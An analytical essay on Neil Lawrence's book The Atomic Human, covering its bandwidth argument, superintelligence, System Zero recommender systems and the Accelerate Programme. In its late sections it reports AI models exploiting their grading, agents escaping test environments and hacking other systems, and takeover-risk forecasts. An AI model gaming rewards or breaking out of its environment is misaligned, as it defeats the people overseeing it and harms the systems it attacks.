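# Neil Lawrence's The Atomic Human and the Accelerate Programme's view of AI

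## What is The Atomic Human, and what does it say sets humans apart from machines?

*The Atomic Human* is a book for general readers by Neil Lawrence, the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Cambridge. Lawrence compares human and machine intelligence and asks whether anything distinctly human will remain once machines have taken over every capability they can. Allen Lane published the book in the UK on 6 June 2024 with the subtitle *Understanding Ourselves in the Age of AI*. PublicAffairs published it in the US and Canada on 3 September, and Lawrence gives the American subtitle as *What Makes us Unique in the Age of AI*.

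Lawrence trained as a mechanical engineer and worked on North Sea oil rigs, taking measurements alongside geologists. His interest in how a machine might encode their expertise led him to machine learning, in which programs learn from data. He spent much of his academic career at Sheffield. According to his online biography, he was Director of Machine Learning at Amazon from 2016 to 2019, where his work included the supply chain. He then moved to Cambridge, where he leads the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery, which trains and supports researchers in using AI.

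The book opens on 8 December 2013 in Mark Zuckerberg's penthouse suite at a casino in Stateline, Nevada. Facebook had invited a handful of machine-learning researchers to the launch of a new laboratory led by Yann LeCun, who told them its focus would be "advancing AI". The phrase surprised Lawrence, whose colleagues associated "AI" with a group that had over-promised. He realised that many of them now regarded intelligence itself as the goal, while he still thought of machine learning as a way to solve problems.

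Lawrence has ties to the industry he criticises. A donation from DeepMind, the AI company that Google bought, supports his chair, according to both the university's announcement (Goddard, 2019) and the book. He is also chief scientist of Trent AI, which looks for security flaws in AI agents and launched with $13 million in seed funding, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI agent security startup Trent AI launches with $13M in funding* (2026). In its own description, which appears in TechIntelPro's *Trent AI raises 13M to secure the agentic age*, the company lists him as one of three co-founders. Trent AI dates from 2025, so it had no part in the book, though Lawrence has since presented a version of the book's figures at a company offsite.

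### The argument from bandwidth

The title comes from Democritus, a Greek philosopher of the fifth century BCE, who held that anyone who kept cutting matter into smaller pieces would eventually reach a piece that no one could cut. The word "atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable". Lawrence applies the idea to people. Each machine that takes over a human task slices something away, and the atomic human is whatever remains when the slicing stops. Nothing might remain, but Lawrence argues that something does, and he begins his case with a measurement of how fast people can communicate.

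Lawrence takes his unit of measurement, the bit, from Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs who wanted to know how much information telephone cables had to carry, whatever the callers were talking about. A bit is the information someone gains from learning the result of one fair coin toss, so two tosses give two bits. Shannon estimated that an average English word contains about twelve bits. Bandwidth is the rate at which a person or machine can pass bits on.

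Lawrence's first case is Jean-Dominique Bauby, the editor-in-chief of French *Elle*, who had a stroke in 1995 that left him almost wholly paralysed but mentally active. Bauby wrote a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, by winking his left eyelid to pick out letters. Each word took him about two minutes, which at 12 bits a word is 6 bits a minute. A person speaking 160 words a minute conveys 1,920 bits, which Lawrence rounds to 2,000. Two computers, he writes, can exchange 60 billion bits a minute, 30 million times the rate of speech. The difference between Bauby and a healthy speaker is small by comparison, and Lawrence likens everyone to a butterfly inside a diving suit.

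A year after the book was published, Lawrence (2025), in *AI and Security*, the slides for the Trent AI offsite, put machine communication at 600 billion bits a minute, 300 million times the rate of speech. The gap was wider than in the book because the machine figure had risen, while the human figure had not changed. The multiplier depends on which connection one picks. The book's figure amounts to one gigabit a second, about what a good home or office network could carry when Lawrence wrote it.

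Being locked in means having more thoughts than one can communicate, so Lawrence compares how much people communicate with how much they compute. Because nobody can count thoughts, he asks how large a computer would have to be to simulate a brain's activity. He answers that it would take the supercomputer the Met Office installed in Exeter in 2016, then the eleventh fastest in the world. He concludes that people are like Formula One cars on bicycle wheels, with immense power that they can hardly get on to the track, while a computer is like a go-kart, with a small engine and tyres to match.

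The ratio behind the comparison is the embodiment factor, which Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, defined seven years before the book:

embodiment factor = computing power / communication bandwidth

For a desktop machine, Lawrence used 10 gigaflops, or ten billion arithmetic operations a second, and a link of one gigabit a second, which gives about 10 operations for every bit the machine can send. For a human, he used a published estimate that a full brain simulation would need an exaflop, or a billion billion operations a second. He divided that by 100 bits a second, rounded up from an estimate of 60 for talking or reading, to get about 10^16, or ten thousand trillion, operations per bit.

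In talks, Lawrence converts the factor into the time needed to transmit everything computed in one second. The table in *Mind and Machine Intelligence*, the notes to one of those talks, gives 20 minutes for a computer, 5 billion years for a speaker and 15 trillion years for Bauby. Lawrence (2026) was still showing these figures in Bedford in July 2026, but they are not quite consistent. A billion billion operations, at one bit each and 2,000 bits a minute, would take roughly 1 billion years to send, rather than 5 billion. Bauby's time should be about 330 times the speaker's, but in the table it is 3,000 times. These errors don't affect the argument, but they are a reason to treat the numbers as illustrations.

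### Do the numbers hold up?

The talk notes give the Met Office machine's speed as "16 billion billion" calculations a second. That cannot be right, because Lawrence's 2017 paper puts the world's fastest supercomputer at about 34 petaflops, or 34 million billion calculations a second. He probably meant 16 million billion. If we take 34 petaflops as a generous ceiling for the Met Office machine, which ranked eleventh, the book's estimate of the brain's computing speed is about thirty times lower than the 2017 paper's. Neither estimate is a measurement, and Lawrence concedes in a footnote that nobody can simulate a brain at any speed because nobody understands how it works.

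The human communication rate has better evidence behind it. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, surveyed tasks from typing to perception and memory, and found that people perform nearly all of them at around 10 bits a second. An advanced typist, for instance, produces 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second. The two researchers told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and that choosing one of them takes about 10 bits.

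Lawrence's 2,000 bits a minute is 33 bits a second, about three times the estimate of ten. Most of the gap comes from different estimates of how much information a word carries. Ten bits a second at 120 words a minute is five bits a word, while Lawrence counts twelve. A listener can guess much of what comes next in a sentence, and predictable words carry less information.

The relevant machine for comparison is now a chip like Nvidia's B200, which is used to train and run large AI models, rather than a 2017 desktop. The B200 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at the low precision these models use. It exchanges data with neighbouring chips at about 1.4 × 10^13 bits a second, and over an ordinary data-centre network link at perhaps 4 × 10^11 bits a second.

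| Case | Operations per second | Bits per second | Embodiment factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer, 2017 paper | 10^10 | 10^9 | 10 |
| AI chip, to neighbouring chips | 2 × 10^15 | 1.4 × 10^13 | about 140 |
| AI chip, over a network link | 2 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^11 | about 5,000 |
| Human, 2017 paper | 10^18 | 100 | 10^16 |
| Human, exaflop brain, Zheng and Meister's rate | 10^18 | 10 | 10^17 |
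| Human, Met Office ceiling, 2017 rate | 3.4 × 10^16 | 100 | 3 × 10^14 |
| Human, Met Office ceiling, book's speech rate | 3.4 × 10^16 | 33 | 10^15 |
| Human, Met Office ceiling, Zheng and Meister's rate | 3.4 × 10^16 | 10 | 3 × 10^15 |

Depending on the inputs, the human factor varies about 300-fold and the machine factor 500-fold. Even so, the lowest human figure is more than ten billion times the highest machine figure, and only a very different way of counting could close that gap. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports one candidate. Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the 10-bit finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could push the rate much higher. If the human rate is multiplied by a thousand to allow for that, the human factor is still tens of millions of times the machine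 factor, so Lawrence's central contrast, that people can share only a minute fraction of what their brains do and computers a far larger one, still holds.

The engine half of the racing-car comparison is out of date. About 17 of these chips reach the Met Office ceiling and 500 reach an exaflop, and large AI data centres hold many thousands. The match is loose because the chips' figures are for lower-precision arithmetic than a supercomputer's. In 2017, Lawrence could write that machines had far less cognitive power than people but deployed it better. By his own proxy for brainpower, machines now have more of that power too.

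A high embodiment factor may have helped shape human intelligence, but it cannot be what makes it unique. The AI chip scores between 14 and 500 times higher than the desktop, but that doesn't make it correspondingly more human, and a computer disconnected from its network would score higher still. The factor also doesn't separate people from other animals, whose brains are busy too and who have no language to report what their brains are doing. Lawrence grants in the 2017 paper that the constraint applies to animals as well.

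Lawrence's diving suit metaphor may fit most people less well than it fits Bauby, who had finished sentences in his head and no quick way to get them out. For everyone else, Lawrence's numerator counts the firing of every neuron, including those that keep a person upright, and very little of that is a thought anyone would want to send. Zheng and Meister ask why people can do only one thing at a time when their senses handle thousands of items in parallel, and they leave the question open. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, raises the possibility that the slow step is forming the next choice. If so, a faster way to communicate would not let people express more thoughts, because the thoughts would not be ready. Lawrence's metaphor depends on people having thoughts ready that they cannot get out quickly, and the evidence does not settle whether they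 do.

### What Lawrence draws from the ratio

Lawrence argues that people can think far more than they can communicate, so they have to choose what to say. A good choice depends on what the listener already knows, wants and suspects, so each person keeps a mental model of the others. Lawrence calls this second-guessing, and he thinks it takes up a large share of the brain's activity because, for most of history, other humans were the most complicated things people met on an ordinary day.

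Lawrence came to this idea by wondering about small talk. When he had half an hour with his research group, they would spend some of it on the weather and the weekend, even though their bandwidth was so scarce. He thinks this chat tells each of them who the others are, which makes the rest of the meeting work. He makes the same point about his own writing. The opening argument of his first chapter takes about 8,000 words, or some 100,000 bits, which two computers could exchange in under a tenth of a millisecond. A reader needs perhaps twenty minutes, and has to have heard of Michelangelo, the Terminator and Amazon deliveries to follow the argument.

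Lawrence's 2017 paper gives the best illustration, a story he got from the screenwriter Beau Willimon. A man knows that his partner's mother is seriously ill. He comes home to find his partner silent on the sofa, goes straight to the kitchen and starts making her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil she bursts into tears, because she now knows that he knows, though neither of them has spoken. Both people already knew almost everything the gesture conveyed, and Lawrence compares it to a parity check, a single bit that computers append to a message to confirm that it arrived intact.

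This part of the argument is stronger than the arithmetic that introduces it, and the dispute over twelve bits or five supports it, because shared context makes the next word guessable and so lets people communicate with so few bits. In 2017 Lawrence went further, speculating that consciousness itself might arise from the inability to communicate mental states directly. He offers no test of that idea, and the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it.

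Second-guessing is less distinctively human than Lawrence sometimes implies, as a system at Amazon, his former employer, shows. When a customer looks at a product, Amazon's computers show a delivery date while the page loads, then work out afterwards how to meet it. Planning every possible delivery in advance would mean considering 10 quadrillion of them, so the system has to simplify and then revise. Lawrence describes it as second-guessing itself, despite its high bandwidth. Scarce time and resources are therefore enough to cause second-guessing, while low bandwidth explains why humans direct so much of it at one another.

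### Vulnerability

In the week the book was published, Lawrence told the University of Cambridge (2024) that the slicing stops "around our vulnerabilities and our limitations, not our capabilities". In Hg's podcast interview *Skin in the game*, he described two parts to this answer. One is the bandwidth limit, and the other, which he thinks may matter more, is that people are fragile and die. Someone who gives part of a short life to a cause or a company gives up something that cannot be replaced. This is why the choice means something to other people, who can hold it against her if it was a bad one. He argues that a machine can improve a decision but can never take responsibility for one.

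Lawrence's argument mixes two different claims. The first is that machines cannot do certain things. He told *New Scientist* that human abilities depend on human limitations, and that no one will emulate this because "machines don't have those limitations baked in and never will". Claims of this kind, including his, have a poor record. According to the talk notes, a computer cannot understand the depth of the six-word story often credited to Hemingway, "For sale: baby shoes, never worn", but today's language models can explain why it is sad. In the book, Lawrence recalls a 2017 Royal Society survey in which the British public regarded painting and poetry as fundamentally human, and he observes that creativity is the one field in which machines have since made unquestionable progress.

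The inference was already weak. Even if an ability arose because its owners were limited, something without those limits may still acquire it, for instance by training on a vast record of what those owners wrote. Lawrence more or less accepts this. He described large language models to Hg as "a technology that can emulate human intelligence", and the book calls them human-analogue machines.

His other claim is that machines do not share the stakes of human life, and better models do not weaken this claim. A digital assistant in Willimon's kitchen could infer from messages and a calendar what had happened, and boil the kettle at the right moment. Lawrence asked in 2017 whether that would be spooky or comforting. Either way, the assistant has not lost anyone and is not going to, and the woman on the sofa knows it. The man's gesture matters because his life can go wrong in the same ways as hers.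 Lawrence adds that if one computer did become attached to another, it could copy itself across and have a permanent companion.

That claim is about a person's position among other people, not about skill. Read this way, the atomic human is a narrower idea than the phrase "human intelligence is unique" suggests, but it is easier to defend. Two qualifications seem fair. Animals die too, and some grieve, so the distinction has to rest on reputation, betrayal and answering for what one has done, which belong to human society. And people can still hand decisions to a machine that has no stake in them, but when a decision turns out badly, either some person or company will have to answer for it or nobody will.

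The writer Norman Lewis rejects this whole approach. In *Will AI redefine what it means to be human?*, he argues that defining people by their limits takes a diminished view of them. Humans fly because they built machines to do what their bodies could not, and in his view this habit of breaking free of limits sets them apart. He thinks Lawrence overlooks the obvious counterpoint that humanity is beginning to solve its bandwidth problem by creating AI.

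Lawrence's book already contains a good reply to the first criticism. He writes that how people overcome their locked-in intelligence is "at the core of the idea of the atomic human", and in the first chapter he credits the printing press with removing a blockage on ideas. He told the university more simply that humanity is "about how we overcome our limitations". Someone with no limits would have nothing to overcome, so he and Lewis are describing the same kind of being, though Lawrence encourages the misreading by often saying that the essence of humanity lies in limitation.

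The bandwidth charge has more merit, though less than Lewis supposes. Cambridge engineers have built a system for nonverbal people with motor disabilities, who often type at between 5 and 20 words a minute. The system suggests whole sentences based on clues such as the user's location, the time of day and the other speaker's identity. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI reduces ‘communication gap’ for nonverbal people by as much as half*, this eliminates between 50% and 96% of the keystrokes. That is a large gain for the user, but in Shannon's terms the keystrokes saved are mostly ones a well-informed listener could have predicted, and the user still has to choose which sentence she means. Her conversation is faster because the engineers gave the machine some of the context that friends already share.

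## Why does Lawrence reject superintelligence, and what does he fear instead?

Lawrence also uses vehicles to attack the best-known warning about AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any mind that far outthinks people in "virtually all domains of interest", and warned that people might not be able to control one. Jack Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing during the war, had already described an "ultraintelligent" machine in the 1960s. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all such work would design a better machine than they could, and that machine would design a better one again. Ray Kurzweil popularised the name "technological singularity" for the moment when this runaway improvement begins, and Lawrence dismisses all these ideas as "hooey".

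His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is a property of a decision, and nobody can judge a decision without knowing its goal and its context.
2. Goals and contexts vary, so intelligence has many dimensions.
3. Things that differ in many dimensions have no single ranking, so nobody can rank decision-makers without knowing what they have to decide.
4. Superintelligence and the singularity both assume such a ranking, so both ideas are flawed.

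The first premise comes from the 2017 paper, in which Lawrence compares two agents with the same goal and the same information. The more intelligent one reaches the goal with fewer resources, such as energy. Someone who kicks a ball over a fence should normally take the shortest route to it, but if it lands in an angry neighbour's garden, a detour behind the bushes may be cleverer. In the book, Lawrence accuses Bostrom and Kurzweil of confusing this property with an entity, "an intelligence". He writes that most people would like their decisions to be more intelligent, but they might disagree about whether to create an artificial being.

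### Ferraris, vans and ultratrumps

Lawrence uses Top Trumps, a children's card game, to show why there is no single ranking. Each card lists scores for something such as a vehicle. A player names a category, and whoever holds the card with the best score takes the other cards. The Ferrari F40 wins on speed, acceleration and price, but it loses to a Ford Transit van on carrying capacity. Which vehicle is better depends on whether the driver wants to win a race or deliver bathroom tiles.

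Lawrence calls this intransitivity and explains it with rock, paper, scissors. Rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, so in a transitive game rock would beat paper, but paper wins. The Ferrari and the van don't show this, because a cycle needs at least three cards. Adding a motorcycle can create a cycle if a card wins by being ahead in two of three categories.

| Vehicle | Top speed | Carrying capacity | Low price |
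|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrari F40 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Motorcycle | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Ford Transit | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

None of the three vehicles is best overall, because the Ferrari is faster and carries more than the motorcycle, the motorcycle is faster and cheaper than the van, and the van carries more and is cheaper than the Ferrari.

A fourth card that came first in every column would beat all three, however many columns there were. Lawrence made such cards at school and calls them ultratrumps. He recalls that they spoiled the game, but that doesn't show that such a card is impossible. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence describes something very close to an ultratrump. It refers to "virtually all domains", so it already treats intelligence as having many dimensions, and the word "virtually" leaves room for a few in which people might still do better.

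The argument therefore needs a further premise, that no ultratrump can exist outside the playground. For vehicles there is a good physical reason, since a car low and light enough to reach 200 miles an hour has no room for tiles. Software faces weaker trade-offs, because a company can run one program that plays chess and another that translates, and send each task to whichever does it better. Lawrence suggests that minds face a trade-off because some human abilities depend on human limitations, but language models have already acquired several abilities that seemed to depend on those limitations.

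Good's runaway needs only machines that keep getting better at designing machines, which is even less than an ultratrump. Lawrence accepts that he can imagine ranking decisions once he knows their context, and designing the next AI model is a context. He also accepts that people have long used each generation of machines to build the next, and concludes that the singularity, so far as it will happen, "already has happened". That is a fair description of faster arithmetic and communication, but it doesn't show that the process has finished.

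An AI system also doesn't have to be better than people at everything to be dangerous. People have nearly wiped out tigers, even though tigers are stronger and faster and have sharper senses. Similarly, an AI system that was much better than people at hacking, planning and persuasion could do great harm even if it was very bad at comforting the bereaved.

### The evidence of late 2026

When Lawrence's book came out, chatbots could write passable poems. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that in the same month Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic counterpart of P versus NP had been open since the late 1970s.

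AI has also improved quickly at ordinary paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects and counted how often their work was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the same test.

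Models did worse on a harder test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own research and found that none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. The two models in the title roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, but Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra on these tasks. Lawrence could fairly cite this as an example of what a single ranking hides.

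These results support Lawrence's view that abilities develop unevenly, and no system yet meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. But the results do not support Lawrence's stronger view that the idea is confused. The best score on one test rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, which is little reason to expect people to stay ahead in the categories they still win.

According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* commentary that today's systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, replied that this is true only "if we squint", and traced the claim to functionalism, the theory that a mind is defined by what it does. Lawrence could not easily use that reply, because his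 definition of intelligence counts only what an agent achieves and the resources it uses.

Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton gave the opposite view to Lawrence's at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to exploit the grading. Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, said that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to control it.

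The figure of three years is a judgement, and nobody can measure such a risk. But Lawrence's argument about rankings does not answer Christiano's worry, which depends only on machines being capable enough in the areas that matter and being trained by a flawed method.

Lawrence also reassures readers that none of the systems he has built with AI, including tools for Formula One designers and algorithms that got Christmas parcels delivered on time, has shown him any ill will. But an agent doesn't need ill will to get out of a test environment and hack other systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have since disclosed that AI agents did this, as Reuters reported in December 2026.

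### System Zero

Lawrence fears much simpler machines. The main conclusion of his 2017 paper is that people should fear intelligence that is not sentient, especially the systems that already choose what they see online. He calls these systems System Zero.

The name System Zero extends a popular theory of the mind. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman divided thought into a quick, responsive System 1 and a slower, more reflective System 2. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt compares the two to an elephant and its rider. The rider plans the day and believes he is in charge, but the elephant may wander off into the forest. Lawrence uses these theories as analogies rather than as brain science, and puts System Zero underneath the elephant, where the rider cannot see it.

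System Zero works by monitoring what people do. A social network records what each user sees and how she responds, and its software fits a mathematical model to predict her response to the next item. The company also runs experiments on millions of people, showing them different versions of a page and keeping whichever gets more clicks. Nobody has to know why the winning version works, so the software can find and exploit a human bias that no one has described.

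Suppose a woman wants to read more widely but clicks on articles that confirm what she already thinks. The company records her clicks but not her wish, so it shows her more of the same. This is why Lawrence describes System Zero as aligned with "what we want, but not what we aspire to". Nobody planned this outcome, which he blames on systems that developers reward for short-term results and a profit motive that favours them.

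He connects this to the bandwidth argument. People can share so little of what they think that some of their motives stay private, and he believes their freedom depends on that privacy. A machine that reconstructs those motives from behaviour takes it away. The concern is older than social media. Lawrence quotes the law professor Arthur Miller, who warned in 1971 that a single reel of tape could hold a twenty-page dossier on every American.

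The distinction between wants and aspirations is less clear than it looks. Lawrence's paper also cites a comparison of the conscious mind to a press secretary, who invents respectable reasons for what the monkey brain has already decided. If that is right, people may state some aspirations only because they sound respectable, and a company that served their stated wishes would not always serve them better. Still, people do sometimes regret an evening of scrolling, and a company can't detect that regret by counting only clicks.

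The effect on beliefs is harder to establish than the effect on attention. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues moved a sample of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. This is evidence against a simple version of Lawrence's claim that these systems build communities around prejudice, though three months may be too short to undo years of habit.

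Lawrence and Christiano agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both describe developers who train a system on something easy to count and get behaviour nobody asked for. Lawrence thinks this is dangerous because the systems are simple and everywhere, while Christiano thinks it becomes more dangerous as systems grow more capable. Anyone worried about System Zero has a reason to take Christiano's argument seriously too.

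### Cambridge Analytica

One of the book's examples is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the personal information of 87 million Facebook users, a figure from Bryan Appleyard's *What will remain of us if the machines take over?* in Engelsberg Ideas. The science writer Brian Clegg objects that a reader of Lawrence would think the firm had been very good at inferring personality from people's "likes". He cites the mathematician David Sumpter's *Outnumbered*, according to which the method was useless for almost every measure and partly successful for perhaps one.

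The research mostly supports Clegg. Lawrence's 2017 paper bases its claim that people are very predictable on *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013). Given the Facebook likes of one Democrat and one Republican, the 2013 model could tell which was which about 85% of the time. It did much worse on personality. The correlation between its predictions and people's questionnaire scores ranged from about 0.3 to 0.43, which leaves more than 80% of the variation unexplained even for openness to experience, the trait it predicted best. Britain's Information Commissioner investigated Cambridge Analytica and concluded in 2020 that the company's predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside its training data. The Commissioner also found that some of the company's staff had doubts about the predictions.

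However, System Zero doesn't need personality scores. A company that tests two headlines on a million people learns which one gets more clicks, even if it can't tell an introvert from an extravert. Cambridge Analytica is a poor example of Lawrence's argument, and ordinary advertising is a better one.

The same period offers better support for his complaint that technology companies do not understand their own systems. After the 2016 US election, Mark Zuckerberg called the suggestion that Facebook had helped elect Donald Trump a "crazy idea". Facebook then spent 11 months investigating and found that a Russian organisation had used the site to reach 126 million Americans, as Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics site at the University of Texas, recounts from the book. Whether or not this changed any votes, the company had not known it was happening.

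### Machines that adapt to people

In 2017, Lawrence wanted developers to build machines that could explain their decisions in human terms, so that people could form a mental picture of them as they do of one another. Large language models come much closer to this than anything that existed then. He calls them human-analogue machines, or HAMs, because he thinks they represent the world using internal features analogous to those the human brain uses to reason.

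Language models also complicate what Lawrence calls the AI fallacy, the belief that machines will adapt to people and serve them, like "Jeeves in a computer". In his view, people have usually adapted to machines instead. They do this when they type bare keywords into a search engine, or choose from a telephone menu instead of describing a problem. With a language model, they can write an ordinary sentence, misspellings included, and get a useful answer. In a passage that Ethics Unwrapped quotes, Lawrence sees the "first glimpses" of real adaptation here, and he immediately asks "how do we prevent it manipulating us?"

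Engelsberg Ideas quotes Lawrence's complaint that System Zero "doesn't understand social context" and doesn't empathise. A language model that handles social context well is more pleasant to deal with, but if its developer rewards it for holding people's attention, it will be better at that too. It can ask users directly about things that their clicks only suggest. Persuasion is also a single ability, so a machine could become dangerously good at it without surpassing people in everything else.

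### Lawrence's view in 2025 and 2026

Lawrence has not softened his rejection of superintelligence. In June 2025, BBC Radio 4's *Neil Lawrence on taking down the 'digital oligarchy'* presented him as having a "more optimistic view" than people who fear that robots will take over. That November, in *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*, he wrote that AI would change the world as much as the car had, but that the promise of superintelligence was "just as silly as the promise of perpetual motion". He asked readers to imagine the car makers of 1925 racing to build a car that needed no fuel.

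The public argument intensified in September 2026, when a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%, and Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this was "not unreasonable". Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, recounts the episode and objects that the AI industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

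On 29 September, Lawrence was the guest on The Health Foundation's podcast episode *Should we worry about AI in health care?* (2026), about how worried people should be after the "doomsday headlines". Two weeks later, at Pembroke College, Cambridge, he returned to perpetual motion in *Information and Intelligence* (Lawrence, 2026), asking whether the superintelligence singularity and the fuelless car share the "same fundamental impossibility".

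His case begins with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so seems to create a useful temperature difference for nothing. One answer to the puzzle is that the demon has to store information about the molecules and eventually erase it. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases heat of at least

k_B × T × log 2

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Thinking therefore has a physical cost, for demons and computers alike.

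Lawrence is developing a mathematical model, which he calls the inaccessible game, to get from this cost to a limit on intelligence. It describes a system that no outsider can observe. Its central rule is that the entropies of the system's separate variables always add to a constant, C. If H is the entropy of the whole system and I is the information its variables share, then I + H = C, so the system can become more disordered only as its parts become less correlated. He admitted in the talk that if this rule is flawed, everything he has built on it fails. He does not yet have a theorem that limits how intelligent a machine can be.

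Even a successful theorem might not help him much. *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* says in a footnote that its comparison strictly applies to a "superintelligence singularity". Physics may well rule out endless improvement, but Nvidia's B200 chip, which draws about a kilowatt, uses around 5 × 10^-13 joules per operation, more than 100 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit. The second law of thermodynamics forbids a car that needs no fuel, but it allows one much faster than a Model T. Good's machines could likewise stop improving well short of any physical limit and still be far more intelligent than people.

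## How far do the book's arguments shape the Accelerate Programme's view of AI?

Lawrence applies his bandwidth argument to organisations as well as individuals. A general or a chief executive can't take in more words a minute than anyone else, however many people report to them, so somebody has to decide what they hear. Lawrence uses the term "information topography" for the structure that determines how information reaches decision-makers. In his view, power lies largely in how that structure filters information.

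One of his examples is General Dwight Eisenhower, who had to decide in June 1944 whether to launch the D-Day landings. Three teams of forecasters studied the weather over the Channel and often disagreed. Eisenhower's chief meteorologist, James Stagg, condensed their arguments into a few minutes of advice. Eisenhower postponed the landings by a day because of a storm, then ordered them for 6 June when Stagg predicted a brief improvement. He could not check the charts himself, so his decision depended on what Stagg passed on and left out.

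Eisenhower still treated the decision as his own. He drafted a note to publish if the landings failed, which ended, "If any blame or fault attaches to the attempt it is mine alone." Lawrence thinks no machine can take that kind of responsibility.

Jeff Bezos faced the same limit at Amazon. The company split its work among small teams, each in charge of one part of a larger system. Engineers call this separation of concerns, and *AI for Science*, a set of workshop slides (Lawrence and Lillicrap, 2026), describes it as "tuned to the human bandwidth limitation". But it means nobody understands the whole system. Bezos partly got round this by making his email address public and forwarding some customers' complaints to the manager responsible, adding only a question mark. That was enough because every manager knew what it meant. The public address also let complaints reach Bezos without passing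 through people who might have preferred to bury them.

### The digital oligarchy and the book's remedies

This is also why Lawrence objects to what he calls the digital oligarchy, the few companies whose power comes from gathering personal data. Through System Zero, they filter what billions of people read. Like Stagg, they have power over what reaches the decision-maker, but nobody appointed them and they profit from the result. CRASSH (2024), Cambridge's humanities research centre, described a choice in its notice of the book's launch between a future in which AI is a tool for people and one in which people "become a tool of AI".

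Above all, Lawrence wants people to keep control of consequential decisions. He also wants institutions to listen to those who live with the results. In a December 2024 talk with the same title as the book, he cited two British failures, the Post Office's Horizon accounting software and Lorenzo, a troubled system for NHS patient records. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of innocent sub-postmasters because Horizon showed shortfalls that did not exist. Lawrence blamed both failures on policy that had lost touch with reality, a poor grasp of local needs and missing feedback loops. He advised involving users at every level, introducing systems in phases and making sure the people running them are technically competent.

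The self-explaining machines that Lawrence proposed in 2017, and called self-aware, are still only a partial remedy. Language models have made fluent explanations easy to produce, but these may not accurately describe how the machine reached its answer.

Brian Clegg, who also criticised the Cambridge Analytica example, complains that the book gives no practical way to reach the future Lawrence wants. The complaint is reasonable, because Lawrence writes in much more detail there about how power accumulates than about how to take it back. He has been more practical elsewhere. In 2019, he and the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix proposed data trusts, in which people pool the rights over their data and appoint trustees to bargain for them. A data trust would give individuals some bargaining power against a large company, though it would need many members before the company had to respond.

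### What the programme does

The Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery was practical from the start, and it was already training researchers in 2020, four years before the book was published. In its online introduction, Accelerate Science (2021) said it existed because scientists needed skills and tools to use machine learning, and machine-learning researchers needed better methods for complex, real-world problems.

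The programme's money comes from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic initiative that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, founded with Wendy Schmidt. An older page names their earlier initiative, Schmidt Futures, as the donor. Lawrence is therefore criticising an industry whose profits help pay for his programme and his chair. Nothing in the programme's documents suggests that the donor shapes its opinions, but the programme is unlikely to attack the digital oligarchy in an annual report to that donor.

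The same older page, from Cambridge's Department of Computer Science and Technology, names Lawrence as the programme's director. Jessica Montgomery now holds that title. She signed Accelerate Science's 2024 and 2025 *Donor Reports* as director of both the programme and ai@cam, the university's wider AI initiative. Lawrence co-signed them as DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning.

More than 700 researchers took the programme's courses in 2025, bringing the total to over 1,500. The courses range from basic Python to diffusion models, which generate images and molecular designs. The most popular course, a workshop on large language models, taught 197 people in six sessions and regularly had a waiting list of more than 100. The programme also runs an AI Clinic, where engineers help researchers choose a model, fix their code or work out whether AI suits their problem. The Clinic advised 100 projects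 from 44 departments and institutions in 2025.

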